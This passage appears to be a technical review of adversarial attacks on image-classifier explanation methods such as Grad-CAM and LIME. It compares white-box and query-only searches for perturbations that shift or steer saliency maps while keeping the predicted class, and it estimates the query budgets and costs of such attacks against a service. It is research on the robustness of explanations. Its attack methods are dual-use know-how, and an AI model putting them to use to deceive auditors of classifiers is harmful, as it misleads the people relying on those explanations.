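Grad-CAM's fourth step hides more information by setting negative sums to zero. Suppose a cell's weighted sum is −2 and the attacker wants that cell to be bright. A perturbation that raises the sum to −1.5 is progress, but the map shows zero before and after. Targeted map attacks are especially likely to face this problem, because the target map may be bright where the original is blank.

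These obstacles don't stop an attacker who has the model's weights, because that attacker can read the sums before step four and calculate how each pixel affects them. When Grad-CAM's own weights are constant, the attacker needs only first derivatives and can leave the ReLUs in place, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues had to replace them. In this respect, Grad-CAM is an easier white-box target than the input gradient.

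### Can an attacker with the weights move Grad-CAM?

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared ten explanation methods, eight of them on convolutional networks, under a white-box attack. They used skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays at 224 × 224 pixels. Their attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, as Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack does, but it also penalises changes of class. It takes 100 steps and changes no pixel value by more than 2/255, a quarter of the limit Ghorbani and colleagues used.

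Repetto and colleagues measured similarity partly with SSIM and partly with a new measure, which they call agreement. It smooths both maps with a 3 × 3 average, scales them to sum to one, and compares them as probability distributions. A value of 1 means identical maps and 0 means no overlap. These are their results for ResNet-50 on the skin photographs, with a simple reduction in contrast for comparison:

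| Method | Agreement, attack | Agreement, lower contrast | SSIM, attack | SSIM, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

(Grad-CAM++ is a variant that also uses second-order gradients.)

Lowering the contrast clearly changed the input gradient but hardly affected Grad-CAM. Under attack, Grad-CAM's map lost far more of its similarity to the original than it did under the contrast change, and a perturbation of less than 1% of the pixel range was enough to change the map. Grad-CAM's stability under a harmless change was therefore a poor guide to its stability under attack.

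Grad-CAM's agreement under attack varied much more from image to image than the input gradient's, with a standard deviation of 0.21 compared with 0.05, so the attack probably moved some Grad-CAM maps a long way and others hardly at all.

Repetto and colleagues group Grad-CAM with the four weaker methods for convolutional networks and the input gradient with the four stronger ones, but this ranking depends on the measure. Across their 12 combinations of network and dataset, Grad-CAM had lower agreement than the input gradient in 11 and higher SSIM in 11. They also conclude that the input gradient is consistently more vulnerable, which contradicts their grouping.

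The agreement measure probably scores gradient maps too high. Under the published definition, two unrelated maps of evenly spread random speckle would score about 0.9, because the smoothed speckle covers the whole picture in both. Two maps with a single bright patch each, in different corners, would score 0. Grad-CAM's maps look more like the patches, so their agreement can drop further. The comparison between the attack and the lower contrast is safer, because it uses the same method and the same measure for both.

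Their other tests fit the idea that Grad-CAM is stable as long as the classifier is. Speckle noise strong enough to cut ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin photographs from 91% to 73% also reduced Grad-CAM's agreement to 0.71. Some of the drop in agreement may come from images whose predicted class had changed.

Two older studies also show that perturbations can control coarse maps, though neither attack preserved the prediction. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) used adversarial patches, which are small areas of an image altered to make the network choose the wrong class. Grad-CAM normally highlights such a patch and so reveals the attack, but their patches also changed what Grad-CAM showed as the cause of the prediction. The effect carried over to another explanation method, which covers parts of the image to see how the prediction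 changes.

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), Zhang and colleagues perturbed images to change the predicted class while keeping the class activation maps looking normal. Because this attack preserves the explanation, it is weaker evidence that an attacker could move a map to a chosen place. The attack is white-box, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker with only query access could train a copy of the classifier from its answers, derive a substitute explanation method from the copy, and run the attack on those. The altered image would then also have to work on the original system.

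All these attacks change the image. Viering and colleagues (2019) manipulated Grad-CAM by altering the network itself, which is a different threat.

### Can queries alone move it?

Huang and colleagues ran both of SAFARI's tests on Grad-CAM. On the 20 ImageNet photographs, the results were:

| Method | Lowest PCC found, class unchanged | $\ln P$ under random noise | Highest PCC found, class changed |
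|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | −4.6 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | −39.2 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | −98.7 | 0.94 |
| FullGrad | 0.32 | −100 | 0.80 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.13 | −4.3 | 0.96 |

The middle column is the best evidence that random pixel noise hardly moves Grad-CAM. The average for gradient × input is about one inconsistent map per 100 tries, while the average for Grad-CAM is almost at SAFARI's floor of −100. The difference is too large to depend on the exact values, because even if a single photograph accounted for the whole gap between Grad-CAM's average and the floor, its $\ln P$ would be only −74.5, or about 4 in 10³³.

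The genetic search still moved Grad-CAM by changing pixels. The average PCC fell to 0.23, well below the threshold of 0.4 and only slightly higher than the 0.16 it reached against gradient × input. Pixel-level black-box attacks can therefore change a Grad-CAM map, but the claim by Williams and colleagues that they have difficulty with Grad-CAM could still be true of attacks with far fewer than SAFARI's 500,000 queries, or of attempts to produce a particular map.

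Coarse output doesn't guarantee stability either. Extremal perturbations also highlights regions instead of separate pixels, because it looks for the part of the image that most strongly activates the chosen output. Yet random noise disrupted its maps about as often as it disrupted those of gradient × input, and the genetic search changed its maps more than those of any other method in the table. Grad-CAM's stability must therefore come partly from how it calculates its grid.

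On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM had no clear advantage in the worst case:

| Network | Lowest PCC, Grad-CAM | Lowest PCC, gradient × input | $\ln P$, Grad-CAM | $\ln P$, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.004 | 0.017 | −35.9 | −20.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.052 | 0.055 | −16.0 | −12.8 |
| VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.077 | −47.5 | −14.4 |
| DLA | 0.008 | 0.074 | −4.3 | −8.5 |

Random noise disrupted Grad-CAM less often than gradient × input on three of the four networks, and more often on DLA. The smaller advantage makes sense if averaging partly explains Grad-CAM's stability. ResNet20's last feature maps have 8 × 8 cells, so each cell covers only 4 × 4 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and averaging over 16 pixels shrinks independent noise by a factor of 4 instead of 32. That can't explain the differences between the four networks, though.

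Huang and colleagues call Grad-CAM vulnerable in one part of their appendix and robust "in most cases" in another. The second remark follows a sentence about explanation-preserving attacks and fits the results of those attacks better. On three of the four CIFAR-10 networks, Grad-CAM was the hardest of four methods for keeping the explanation unchanged while changing the predicted class. On ImageNet it was one of the easiest, with a PCC of 0.94.

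Huang and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's vulnerability to sharp curvature in the network's loss. This can't be the whole explanation for a network such as ResNet20, which averages its last feature maps before the final weighted sum. If they applied Grad-CAM to those feature maps and the raw class score, the gradients were constant, so the search must have altered the Grad-CAM map by changing the feature maps.

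A map that changes little under most perturbations should be easier for an attacker to preserve. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack that tries to preserve the CAM map, with a high success rate and relatively few queries. It measured preservation as the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after the attack, divided by their combined area. The median was above 0.9 on ResNet and DenseNet, but the results on VGG and Inception-v3 were less stable. On average, though, input-gradient maps overlapped more than CAM maps, so a coarse map isn't always the easiest to preserve.

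A group at Kagoshima University has tried to mislead explanations without changing the predicted class, using only queries to the model. In *A Study on Black-Box Adversarial Attack for Image Interpreters*, Hirose, Tajima and Ono (2023) report that they did this with an evolutionary search. *Black-box Adversarial Attack against Visual Interpreters for Deep Neural Networks*, also from 2023, uses a search called Sep-CMA-ES to shift the focus of explanation methods such as Grad-CAM to a different part of the image.

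Sep-CMA-ES keeps a current best guess and a separate noise strength for each variable. Each round, it draws new candidates around the guess, ranks them, and moves the guess towards the better ones. It then increases the noise for variables where large changes did well and reduces it elsewhere. Because it uses only the ranks, it can use very small differences between Grad-CAM maps if the service returns enough decimal places.

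The fuller version of this search, CMA-ES, also learns which variables should change together. For a colour picture with 150,528 values, this requires storing about 11.3 billion numbers. The "separable" version drops this information, so it needs far less memory but is less suited to patterns in which many pixels have to change together. The number of queries therefore depends heavily on what the search adjusts. In *A Preliminary Study on Utilization of Discrete Wavelet Transforms*, Hirose and Ono (2024) examined wavelet transforms as an alternative to raw pixel values. A wavelet transform describes a picture by coarse and fine patterns, so changing one coarse coefficient alters a whole patch.

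In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Image Interpreters under Black-box Condition*, Hirose, Mukaida and Ono (2024) report that a targeted attack using Sep-CMA-ES could make an image's explanation resemble that of another chosen image without changing the predicted label. They name Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation as examples of explanation methods at risk. If the result holds for Grad-CAM with a modest number of queries, an attacker can steer its maps toward a chosen target.

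### Is Grad-CAM robust, or just hard to search?

The white-box results show that effective perturbations exist. When a query-based attack fails to move a Grad-CAM map on an ordinary network, the more likely cause is therefore a weak search or too few queries. This isn't certain for any given image, because Repetto and colleagues' results varied widely between images.

SAFARI's final PCCs show that an untargeted search can eventually do almost as well against Grad-CAM as against gradient × input, but they don't show whether it takes longer. Huang and colleagues gave the search the same large query budget against both methods, and published curves of progress by round only for gradient × input. An attack on Grad-CAM could need 10 times as many queries to bring the PCC below 0.4 and still reach a similar result after 500,000.

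A direct test would run a white-box attack and a query-based one on the same images, with the same perturbation limit, and record the PCC as the queries accumulate. If the white-box attack lowered the PCC to 0.1 but the query-based attack left it at 0.9, the query-based search would have missed a perturbation that exists. If both left it at 0.9, there would be some reason to call the map robust at that image. The test would take little time for anyone with their own copy of the network. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured on CelebA pictures, computing 500,000 Grad-CAM maps takes about 44 seconds.

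## Why is LIME hard to steer although it is unstable?

LIME scores superpixels by switching them on and off, without using gradients. A tiny change to the pixels can produce a very different map, and sometimes rerunning LIME on the same image can too. An attacker may therefore get a different map after a few tries, but learns very little from each query about how to reach a particular one.

### How LIME scores a picture

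Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure for images:

1. Cut the image into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, switch every superpixel off with probability 1/2 by painting it in its own average colour.
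3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the score of the class to explain.
4. Weight the copies, giving more weight to those with fewer superpixels off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are on.

The fitted model has one coefficient $\beta_j$ per superpixel, and these coefficients are the map. If $z_{ij}$ is 1 when superpixel $j$ is on in copy $i$, $y_i$ is the score of that copy and $\pi_i$ is its weight, LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

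$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2$$

The last term keeps the coefficients small, but it has little effect with 1,000 copies and 100 superpixels. If there are many copies and they all have the same weight, the result of Garreau and Mardaoui reduces to a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

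For example, LIME might cut a photograph of a dog into four superpixels: head, body, grass and sky. With the grass off, the "dog" scores are

| | Body on | Body off |
|---|---|---|
| Head on | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Head off | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Turning the grass on adds 0.04 to each score and turning the sky on adds nothing, so their coefficients are 0.04 and 0. The average score is 0.55 higher with the head on than off, so the head's coefficient is 0.55. The body's is 0.25. LIME's default weights raise the head's and body's coefficients slightly, to 0.57 and 0.27.

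### Why do small pixel changes give so little guidance?

The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of gradient maps, $f = x_1 + 50x_2^2$, shows how LIME differs from a derivative. Suppose each pixel is its own superpixel and "off" means black. At $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0$, the LIME map is (0.5, 0). Raising $x_2$ to 0.02 and lowering $x_1$ to 0.48 changes the gradient map from (1, 0) to (1, 2), but the LIME map only changes to (0.48, 0.02). LIME's value for the second pixel stays small because turning that pixel off lowers the score by only 0.02, even though the score is now steep in that pixel.

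The masked copies are also very different from the original image. With 50 superpixels, a typical copy has about 25 masked, and only about three copies in a million have fewer than 10 masked. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Both methods measure the effect of a large change to the image, so the slope at any one point matters much less.

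As long as the superpixels stay the same, an attacker can change the map only by changing the scores of masked copies. If a perturbation changes none of those scores by more than $\eta$, then by the formula above no coefficient changes by more than $2\eta$. This doesn't rule out an attack. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) point out in *Inpainting Insights* that masking produces unnatural images on which a classifier can behave unpredictably. A prediction-preserving attack has to keep the class only on the intact image. If the superpixels are fixed, an attacker with the model's weights could calculate how each pixel affects the masked scores using only first derivatives.

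A search that changes pixels separately also has difficulty because each LIME coefficient covers many pixels. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 masked images. In a 224 × 224 image, each superpixel then covers about 1,000 pixels, which all have the same value in the map. A targeted map attack usually takes its target map from another image, whose superpixels have different borders, so an exact match may be impossible.

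LIME can also miss a small but decisive detail inside a large superpixel. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier of scanned documents that sometimes relied on printed identification codes. In 15 of the 60 documents they checked, LIME ranked the code as the most important region when each block of text was a separate region. With ordinary superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

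LIME's random masks add noise to whatever the attacker measures. Suppose the scores of the masked copies scatter around the linear fit with a standard deviation of $s$. With $n$ equally weighted copies, each coefficient then has a random error of about

$$\sigma \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For $s = 0.2$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is 0.013. If a perturbation raises a coefficient by 0.001, the attacker would have to average about 320 maps of each image for the effect to be as large as the noise. NES averages over many candidates, so it doesn't need every comparison to be reliable, but the noise still makes its gradient estimate less accurate.

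A service could avoid this noise by using the same masks for every query. That would make its maps repeatable, but it would also make the attacker's comparisons much less noisy.

### What if the perturbation moves the superpixels?

A perturbation can also change the map by moving the borders that quickshift draws, even if the classifier treats every part of the picture as before. In the dog example, suppose a little noise makes quickshift merge the head and the body. In the same table, the score is 0.90 with the merged superpixel on and 0.10 with it off, so its coefficient is 0.80. The importance of the body therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.80.

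Splitting a superpixel can have the opposite effect. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a shape is bright and 0 otherwise. A superpixel that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of about 1. If the shape spans $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 0.5 for two and 0.25 for three.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise can greatly affect how superpixels form, and therefore which areas LIME marks as relevant. Huang and colleagues measured the effect by running SAFARI's tests twice, once letting the perturbation redraw the superpixels and once keeping the original ones. They used 200 masked images per map. The last column converts their average $\ln P$ into a typical chance that random noise keeps the class but lowers the PCC below 0.4:

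| Dataset | Superpixels | Lowest PCC found | Chance under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Redrawn | 0.00007 | 69% |
| MNIST | Fixed | 0.36 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 | Redrawn | 0.0001 | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 0.0004 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ (SAFARI's floor) |
| CelebA | Redrawn | 0.00001 | 1.7% |
| CelebA | Fixed | 0.35 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ (SAFARI's floor) |

Under random noise, nearly all of LIME's instability in this test came from shifts in the superpixel borders. Sampling noise can't have been the main cause, because fresh masks would also have changed the maps made with fixed superpixels. Either the sampling noise was small or Huang and colleagues reused the same masks.

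With fixed superpixels, the genetic search still made the maps inconsistent on average, though only just on MNIST and CelebA. On CIFAR-10 it removed almost all correlation with the original map. An attacker can therefore sometimes change LIME's coefficients through the classifier alone, by changing individual pixels.

Moving borders make a targeted search harder because they cause sudden jumps that have little to do with whether the attacker is getting closer to the target. They might also help the attacker save queries. Quickshift doesn't use the classifier, so an attacker who knew the service's settings could run it locally to look for perturbations that merge or split chosen superpixels. The attacker would still need to query the service to learn how the new superpixels score. No published attack on LIME seems to have tried this.

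### Is LIME less stable than gradient maps?

The best-known evidence that it is comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They compared LIME and SHAP with the input gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. For each image $x$, they searched for the nearby image $x'$ whose map changed most relative to the size of the perturbation:

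$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|g(x') - g(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

No pixel could change by more than 0.1. The attack used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next image to try based on the results so far. It was limited to 200 tries per image for most explanation methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which took longer to compute.

On 100 MNIST digits, small perturbations significantly affected every method, LIME the most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute this to LIME's superpixels. They plot the values of $\hat L$ but don't list them, so the size of the difference is hard to state. When they added ordinary random noise to a digit, the class probability barely changed, but the LIME and occlusion maps changed dramatically. They conclude that methods such as LIME and SHAP are generally less stable than gradient methods.

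LIME had the worst result despite getting a fifth as many tries, which makes this more convincing. The ratio is a doubtful way to compare methods, though. Doubling every score in a map doubles $\hat L$, and the paper doesn't mention putting the maps on a common scale. LIME's random masks also inflate the ratio. If two runs on the same image give maps 0.5 apart, a perturbation of size 0.01 would give a ratio of about 50 even if it had no effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't report how much the maps varied between runs on an unchanged digit.

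They also tested natural photographs, but only a few, because the search took too much computation at 224 × 224 pixels. In their published example, which uses an input gradient map, the perturbed photograph of a dog got almost the same probability as the original (0.7307 against 0.7308) but a very different map.

SAFARI's results support their ranking with a measure that ignores scale. On CIFAR-10, about 2% of random perturbations made the LIME map inconsistent. For gradient × input, the typical rate was at most about 0.02% on each of the four networks.

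More masked images per map might be expected to help. Huang and colleagues tried 50, 200 and 500, with about 40 superpixels. These are the typical chances of an inconsistent map under random noise:

| Method and dataset | 50 masked images | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, MNIST | 63% | 69% | 73% |
| LIME, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| LIME, CelebA | 31% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| SHAP, MNIST | 70% | 68% | 71% |
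| SHAP, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| SHAP, CelebA | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

They conclude that more masked images don't significantly improve robustness. That fits their worst cases, where the genetic search brought the PCC down to 0.0016 or less in every row and column of the table. But the conclusion is too strong for LIME on CelebA, where going from 50 to 500 masked images made inconsistent maps nearly 80 times rarer under random noise. With 50, LIME has barely more masked images than coefficients to estimate, so those maps were probably very noisy to begin with. More masked images reduce that noise but don't stop the segment borders from moving.

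The explanation-preserving attack was comparatively easy. For both methods and all sample sizes, SAFARI found misclassified images whose maps had an average PCC of at least 0.83 with the original maps, and keeping the superpixels fixed did not prevent this.

### How much does LIME vary on an unchanged image?

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise. Later measurements vary a lot with the images and settings.

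Lindl and colleagues ran default LIME 10 times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed. The runs' agreement on the ranking of the 10 most important superpixels averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. This is good agreement, although noise should affect the top superpixels least.

Telnoff and colleagues got less reassuring results on scanned documents. They compared the ranking of all regions between repeated runs:

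| Regions | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 |
| SLIC superpixels (another common algorithm) | 0.79 |
| Blocks of text | 0.93 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 |

Maps with fewer regions needed fewer masked images to become stable. Perturbations also cannot move the borders of a fixed grid, so a service could remove the largest source of instability in SAFARI's tests by using a grid, although its regions would cut through objects.

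*GLIME* (2023) shows an image for which two LIME runs at the default kernel width differed notably, even with 16,384 masked images each. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that random sampling sometimes makes LIME's coefficients all tiny and nearly equal.

Nearly equal coefficients are a particular problem for PCC. If the true coefficients have a standard deviation of $S$ across equally large superpixels, and each has a random error of $\sigma$, two runs on the same image have a correlation of roughly

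$$\text{PCC} \approx \frac{S^2}{S^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With the earlier error of 0.013 and no attack, a spread of $S = 0.03$ gives a PCC of about 0.85. A spread of 0.01 gives about 0.38, which counts as inconsistent under Huang and colleagues' rule of thumb.

### Changing a map and directing it

An explanation is unstable if its map changes when the image hardly does, but steering it requires the attacker to control what the map changes to. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured instability, as did SAFARI with its prediction-preserving search.

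SAFARI's very low PCCs are therefore weak evidence that an attack can control where LIME places importance. Suppose every redrawing of the superpixels gave an essentially random map, with PCCs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. About one map in 10,000 would then have a PCC between 0 and 0.0001. A search could find one by trying enough images, even with no way to move importance to a chosen place.

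The opposite claim, that LIME resists steering, also lacks a direct test. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues didn't include LIME in their targeted map attack. When Williams and colleagues say that pixel-level black-box attacks struggle with LIME, the mechanisms above make this plausible for an attacker with a chosen target. For one who only wants a different map, SAFARI's results point the other way. (Model manipulation can direct LIME's maps, as Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, show, but that is a different threat from altering an image.)

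Any test of an attack on LIME should include repeated runs on the unaltered image, because the search can succeed by luck. Suppose repeated maps of the same image have an average PCC of 0.75 with a reference map, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If an attacker submitted the unaltered image 50,000 times and kept the map with the lowest PCC, that PCC would be about 0.41, almost low enough to count as inconsistent. The next run would probably give a PCC near 0.75 again.

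A fair test would therefore run LIME several times on the finished adversarial image, with fresh masks each time, and compare those maps with several maps of the original. The attack has an effect only if maps of the two images differ more than repeated maps of the same image do. If the attack aims for a particular target map, the adversarial image's maps should also be closer to that target than maps of randomly perturbed images are.

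*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows how much it can matter to compare a change in LIME's explanations with LIME's own variation between runs, though it used tables of data instead of images and involved no attacker. It tested whether sorting numbers into a few bins changes the explanations. They changed in all six conditions, but by more than the variation between runs in only two.

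### Who pays for the masked images?

One LIME map with 1,000 masked images takes 1,000 model evaluations, so an attack with AttaXAI's budget of 50,000 queries would take 50 million per image. Lindl and colleagues needed about 4.4 seconds per default LIME map on a modern graphics processor, so 50,000 maps would take about two and a half days. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported around 10 minutes per map for an image classifier. At that speed, the same attack would have taken almost a year.

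If the service computes the maps, it pays for the 50 million evaluations, and the attacker pays the service's fee for 50,000 queries. A service that charged the same for every kind of map would lose money on the attacker, so it would have good reason to limit the number of LIME maps per account, even if it never suspected an attack.

LIME needs only class scores, so an attacker can also run it against a service that returns no saliency maps. This would make sense if someone else, such as an auditor, were going to explain the altered image with LIME later. The attacker would then pay for each masked image as a separate query. Ilyas and colleagues cite a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a commercial image filter, and at that rate 50 million queries would cost $120,000.

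If attackers ran LIME themselves, they could at least choose the masks. Using the same masks for every candidate would remove much of the noise from the comparisons, and using only 100 during the search would cut the cost to $12,000. They would then have to check that the finished image still worked with 1,000 fresh masks, because the auditor's copy of LIME would draw its own masks.

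## Do attacks with fewer adjustable parameters do better?

An attacker can alter a 224 × 224 colour picture by changing each of its 150,528 pixel values separately or by adding coloured circles. Each circle is described by seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A hundred circles therefore take 700 numbers, 215 times fewer than the pixel values.

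Williams and colleagues attack explanations with circles like these, placed over the image and adjusted by an evolutionary strategy. They report in their abstract that the attack outperforms state-of-the-art attacks on medical and natural images and can adapt to explanation methods of different coarseness. The abstract doesn't name the datasets or the rival attacks. It also gives no query counts, distortion limits or separate results for Grad-CAM and LIME, so readers can't tell from it how large the advantage is. Phoenix Williams, the first author, had already used evolving circles to fool classifiers, and those results help show where an advantage might come from.

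### How the circles evolve

In Art-Attack, Williams and Li tried to make CIFAR-10 classifiers output a chosen wrong class. They borrowed their search from evolutionary art, in which a program builds a picture out of overlapping transparent shapes. SAFARI's genetic algorithm keeps 1,000 images at a time, but Art-Attack keeps a single set of shapes. With circles, it works like this:

1. Place the circles at random.
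2. Copy the set and alter one circle in the copy, either by shifting some of its seven numbers or by drawing new ones. Occasionally, also change the order in which circles overlap.
3. Draw the new set over the original image, then pull back any pixel value that has moved by more than 0.05.
4. Submit the result. Keep the copy if the target class has gained on the other classes, and otherwise go back to the old set.
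5. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier outputs the target class or 10,000 queries run out.

Each round uses one query. The longer the search goes without progress, the more often it draws new numbers instead of shifting the old ones. After 14 failed rounds in a row, it always draws new ones, which helps it escape a dead end.

The limit in step 3 reduces the effect of transparency. Suppose a pixel value is 0.5 and a half-transparent circle has a colour value of 0.9. Ordinary blending would give 0.7, but the limit cuts this to 0.55, the same as for an opaque circle. Most circles therefore just raise or lower each colour channel by 0.05 inside a disc, and the picture's texture stays visible.

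The same loop could attack an explanation map. The attacker would keep a copy only if the class stayed the same and the map moved either further from the original or closer to a target.

### Are fewer parameters enough?

Williams and Li attacked three networks, trying to turn each of 100 images into all nine other classes. They also tried triangles and rectangles, and compared the results with an older attack that recolours a few single pixels by any amount. The ranges cover the three networks:

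| What the attack adds | Numbers adjusted | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 5 | 4–10% | 550–805 |
| 5 pixels | 25 | 13–27% | 2,756–3,251 |
| 5 circles | 35 | 54–59% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 75–83% | 944–1,095 |
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73–81% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89–96% | 1,199–1,556 |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90–96% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94–99% | 893–1,089 |

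The attack with the most parameters did best. Recolouring one pixel takes only an easy search over five numbers, but it rarely fools the classifier, however well the attacker chooses the pixel. Many more of the images that a hundred circles can produce will work, although the circles are harder to adjust.

The average query counts evidently leave out failed attacks, since an attack that fails more than 90% of the time would otherwise average over 9,000 queries. Leaving them out makes small sets of circles look more efficient than they are. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, attacks with five circles average about 4,800 queries on the first network, and attacks with 100 circles average about 1,070.

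Using more shapes didn't always help. With triangles and rectangles, the number of queries grew with the number of shapes, and the success rate eventually fell. Williams and Li had limited the radius of the circles but not the size of the other shapes, and they suggest that this limit prevented the same problem with circles by keeping the changes local.

Art-Attack also beat GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, and the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues. Both adjusted only 192 numbers, an 8 × 8 grid with three colour channels, which they smoothly enlarged to the size of the image. In its best setting, Art-Attack used up to 50% fewer queries than they did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using circles, because the search methods also differed, and Williams and Li kept most of the other attacks' original settings, which may not have suited these networks.

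Still, 700 numbers is far fewer than 150,528. By the dimension argument for NES, an estimate from 50 samples would have a cosine of about 0.26 with the true gradient instead of 0.02, and a thousand such estimates would be equivalent to about 67 exact steps instead of a third of one. The formula is only a rough guide, because the steps can only reach images that can be drawn with circles and the loss jumps slightly whenever a centre moves to the next pixel.

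Searching fewer parameters also allows better search methods. Full CMA-ES takes far too much memory for 150,528 pixel values, but for 700 parameters it would have to store only about 245,000 numbers.

The number of parameters an attack needs also depends on the map. A targeted map attack on an input gradient has to match 50,176 values, which 100 circles with 700 adjustable numbers generally can't do. A 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid has only 49 values, so the same circles might come close.

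### Why would a coarse map respond to a circle?

In the earlier brightness example for a 7 × 7 grid, random noise of 8 levels per pixel typically changed a cell by 0.25. A circle that raises every pixel in the cell's block by 8 levels changes the cell by 8, or 32 times as much, without changing any pixel more than the noise did.

Art-Attack's rule for circle size happens to suit such a grid. The largest radius is the picture's height plus its width, divided by 12. This is about 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and would be 37 on a 224 × 224 picture, enough to cover an area of slightly more than four Grad-CAM cells. Changing this limit would be a simple way to adapt the attack to different explanation methods. For example, an attacker could choose a smaller one for a pixel-level map.

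Larger effects also make candidates easier to compare, especially if the service rounds its maps.

Network units that detect edges and textures respond to a circle's border, though, and not to the even shift inside it. Circles should therefore work best on cells that depend on colour and brightness, and less well on those that depend on fine texture. An attacker who has the network's weights could calculate a better pattern, but one without them can find useful circles by trial and error. Even without the weights, an attacker doesn't have to use circles. SAFARI shifted Grad-CAM's heatmap by changing separate pixels, but its search used 500,000 queries.

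The argument is weaker for LIME. Because LIME normally paints a switched-off superpixel in its average colour, an even shift across the whole superpixel is still there when it is off. For example, take a superpixel of two pixels that adds $2x_1 + x_2$ to the class score, with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$:

| Circle | Score with superpixel on | Score with superpixel off | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
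| None | 1.400 | 1.200 | 0.200 |
| Adds 0.05 to both pixels | 1.550 | 1.350 | 0.200 |
| Adds 0.05 to the first pixel | 1.500 | 1.275 | 0.225 |

The circle that covers the whole superpixel doesn't change the coefficient, but the one that covers half of it does. Real networks aren't linear, so covering the whole superpixel would usually change the coefficient somewhat. If LIME painted the superpixel black instead, the first circle would raise the coefficient by 0.15.

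Circles might affect LIME more by moving the superpixels. Pixel noise moves superpixel borders haphazardly, but a circle might let the attacker choose where a border goes, because the edge of a coloured disc could become one. Running the attack with the original superpixels held fixed, as Huang and colleagues did with SAFARI, would show how much of its effect on LIME comes from moving the borders.

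### Can people see the circles?

A limit of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels out of 255. A disc of that strength may be invisible on grass or fur, but viewers might notice its outline on a clear sky or the dark background of a scan. Pixel noise of the same strength would look more like grain.

The usual similarity measures can miss this difference. For an image patch with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, raising every pixel by 0.05 gives a mean squared error of 0.0025, and so does randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.05. But the SSIM with the original is 0.995 for the uniform shift and about 0.70 for the noise. Where the edge of a disc runs through the middle of the patch, the SSIM is about 0.90. An attack with circles therefore has an advantage if visibility is measured by SSIM, whether or not people find its changes less visible.

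Comparing attacks by success rate is of little use unless they share a distortion limit. In Art-Attack's experiments, the competing attack AutoZOOM reached the target class every time, but its largest pixel changes averaged more than 0.4 and it never met the limit of 0.05.

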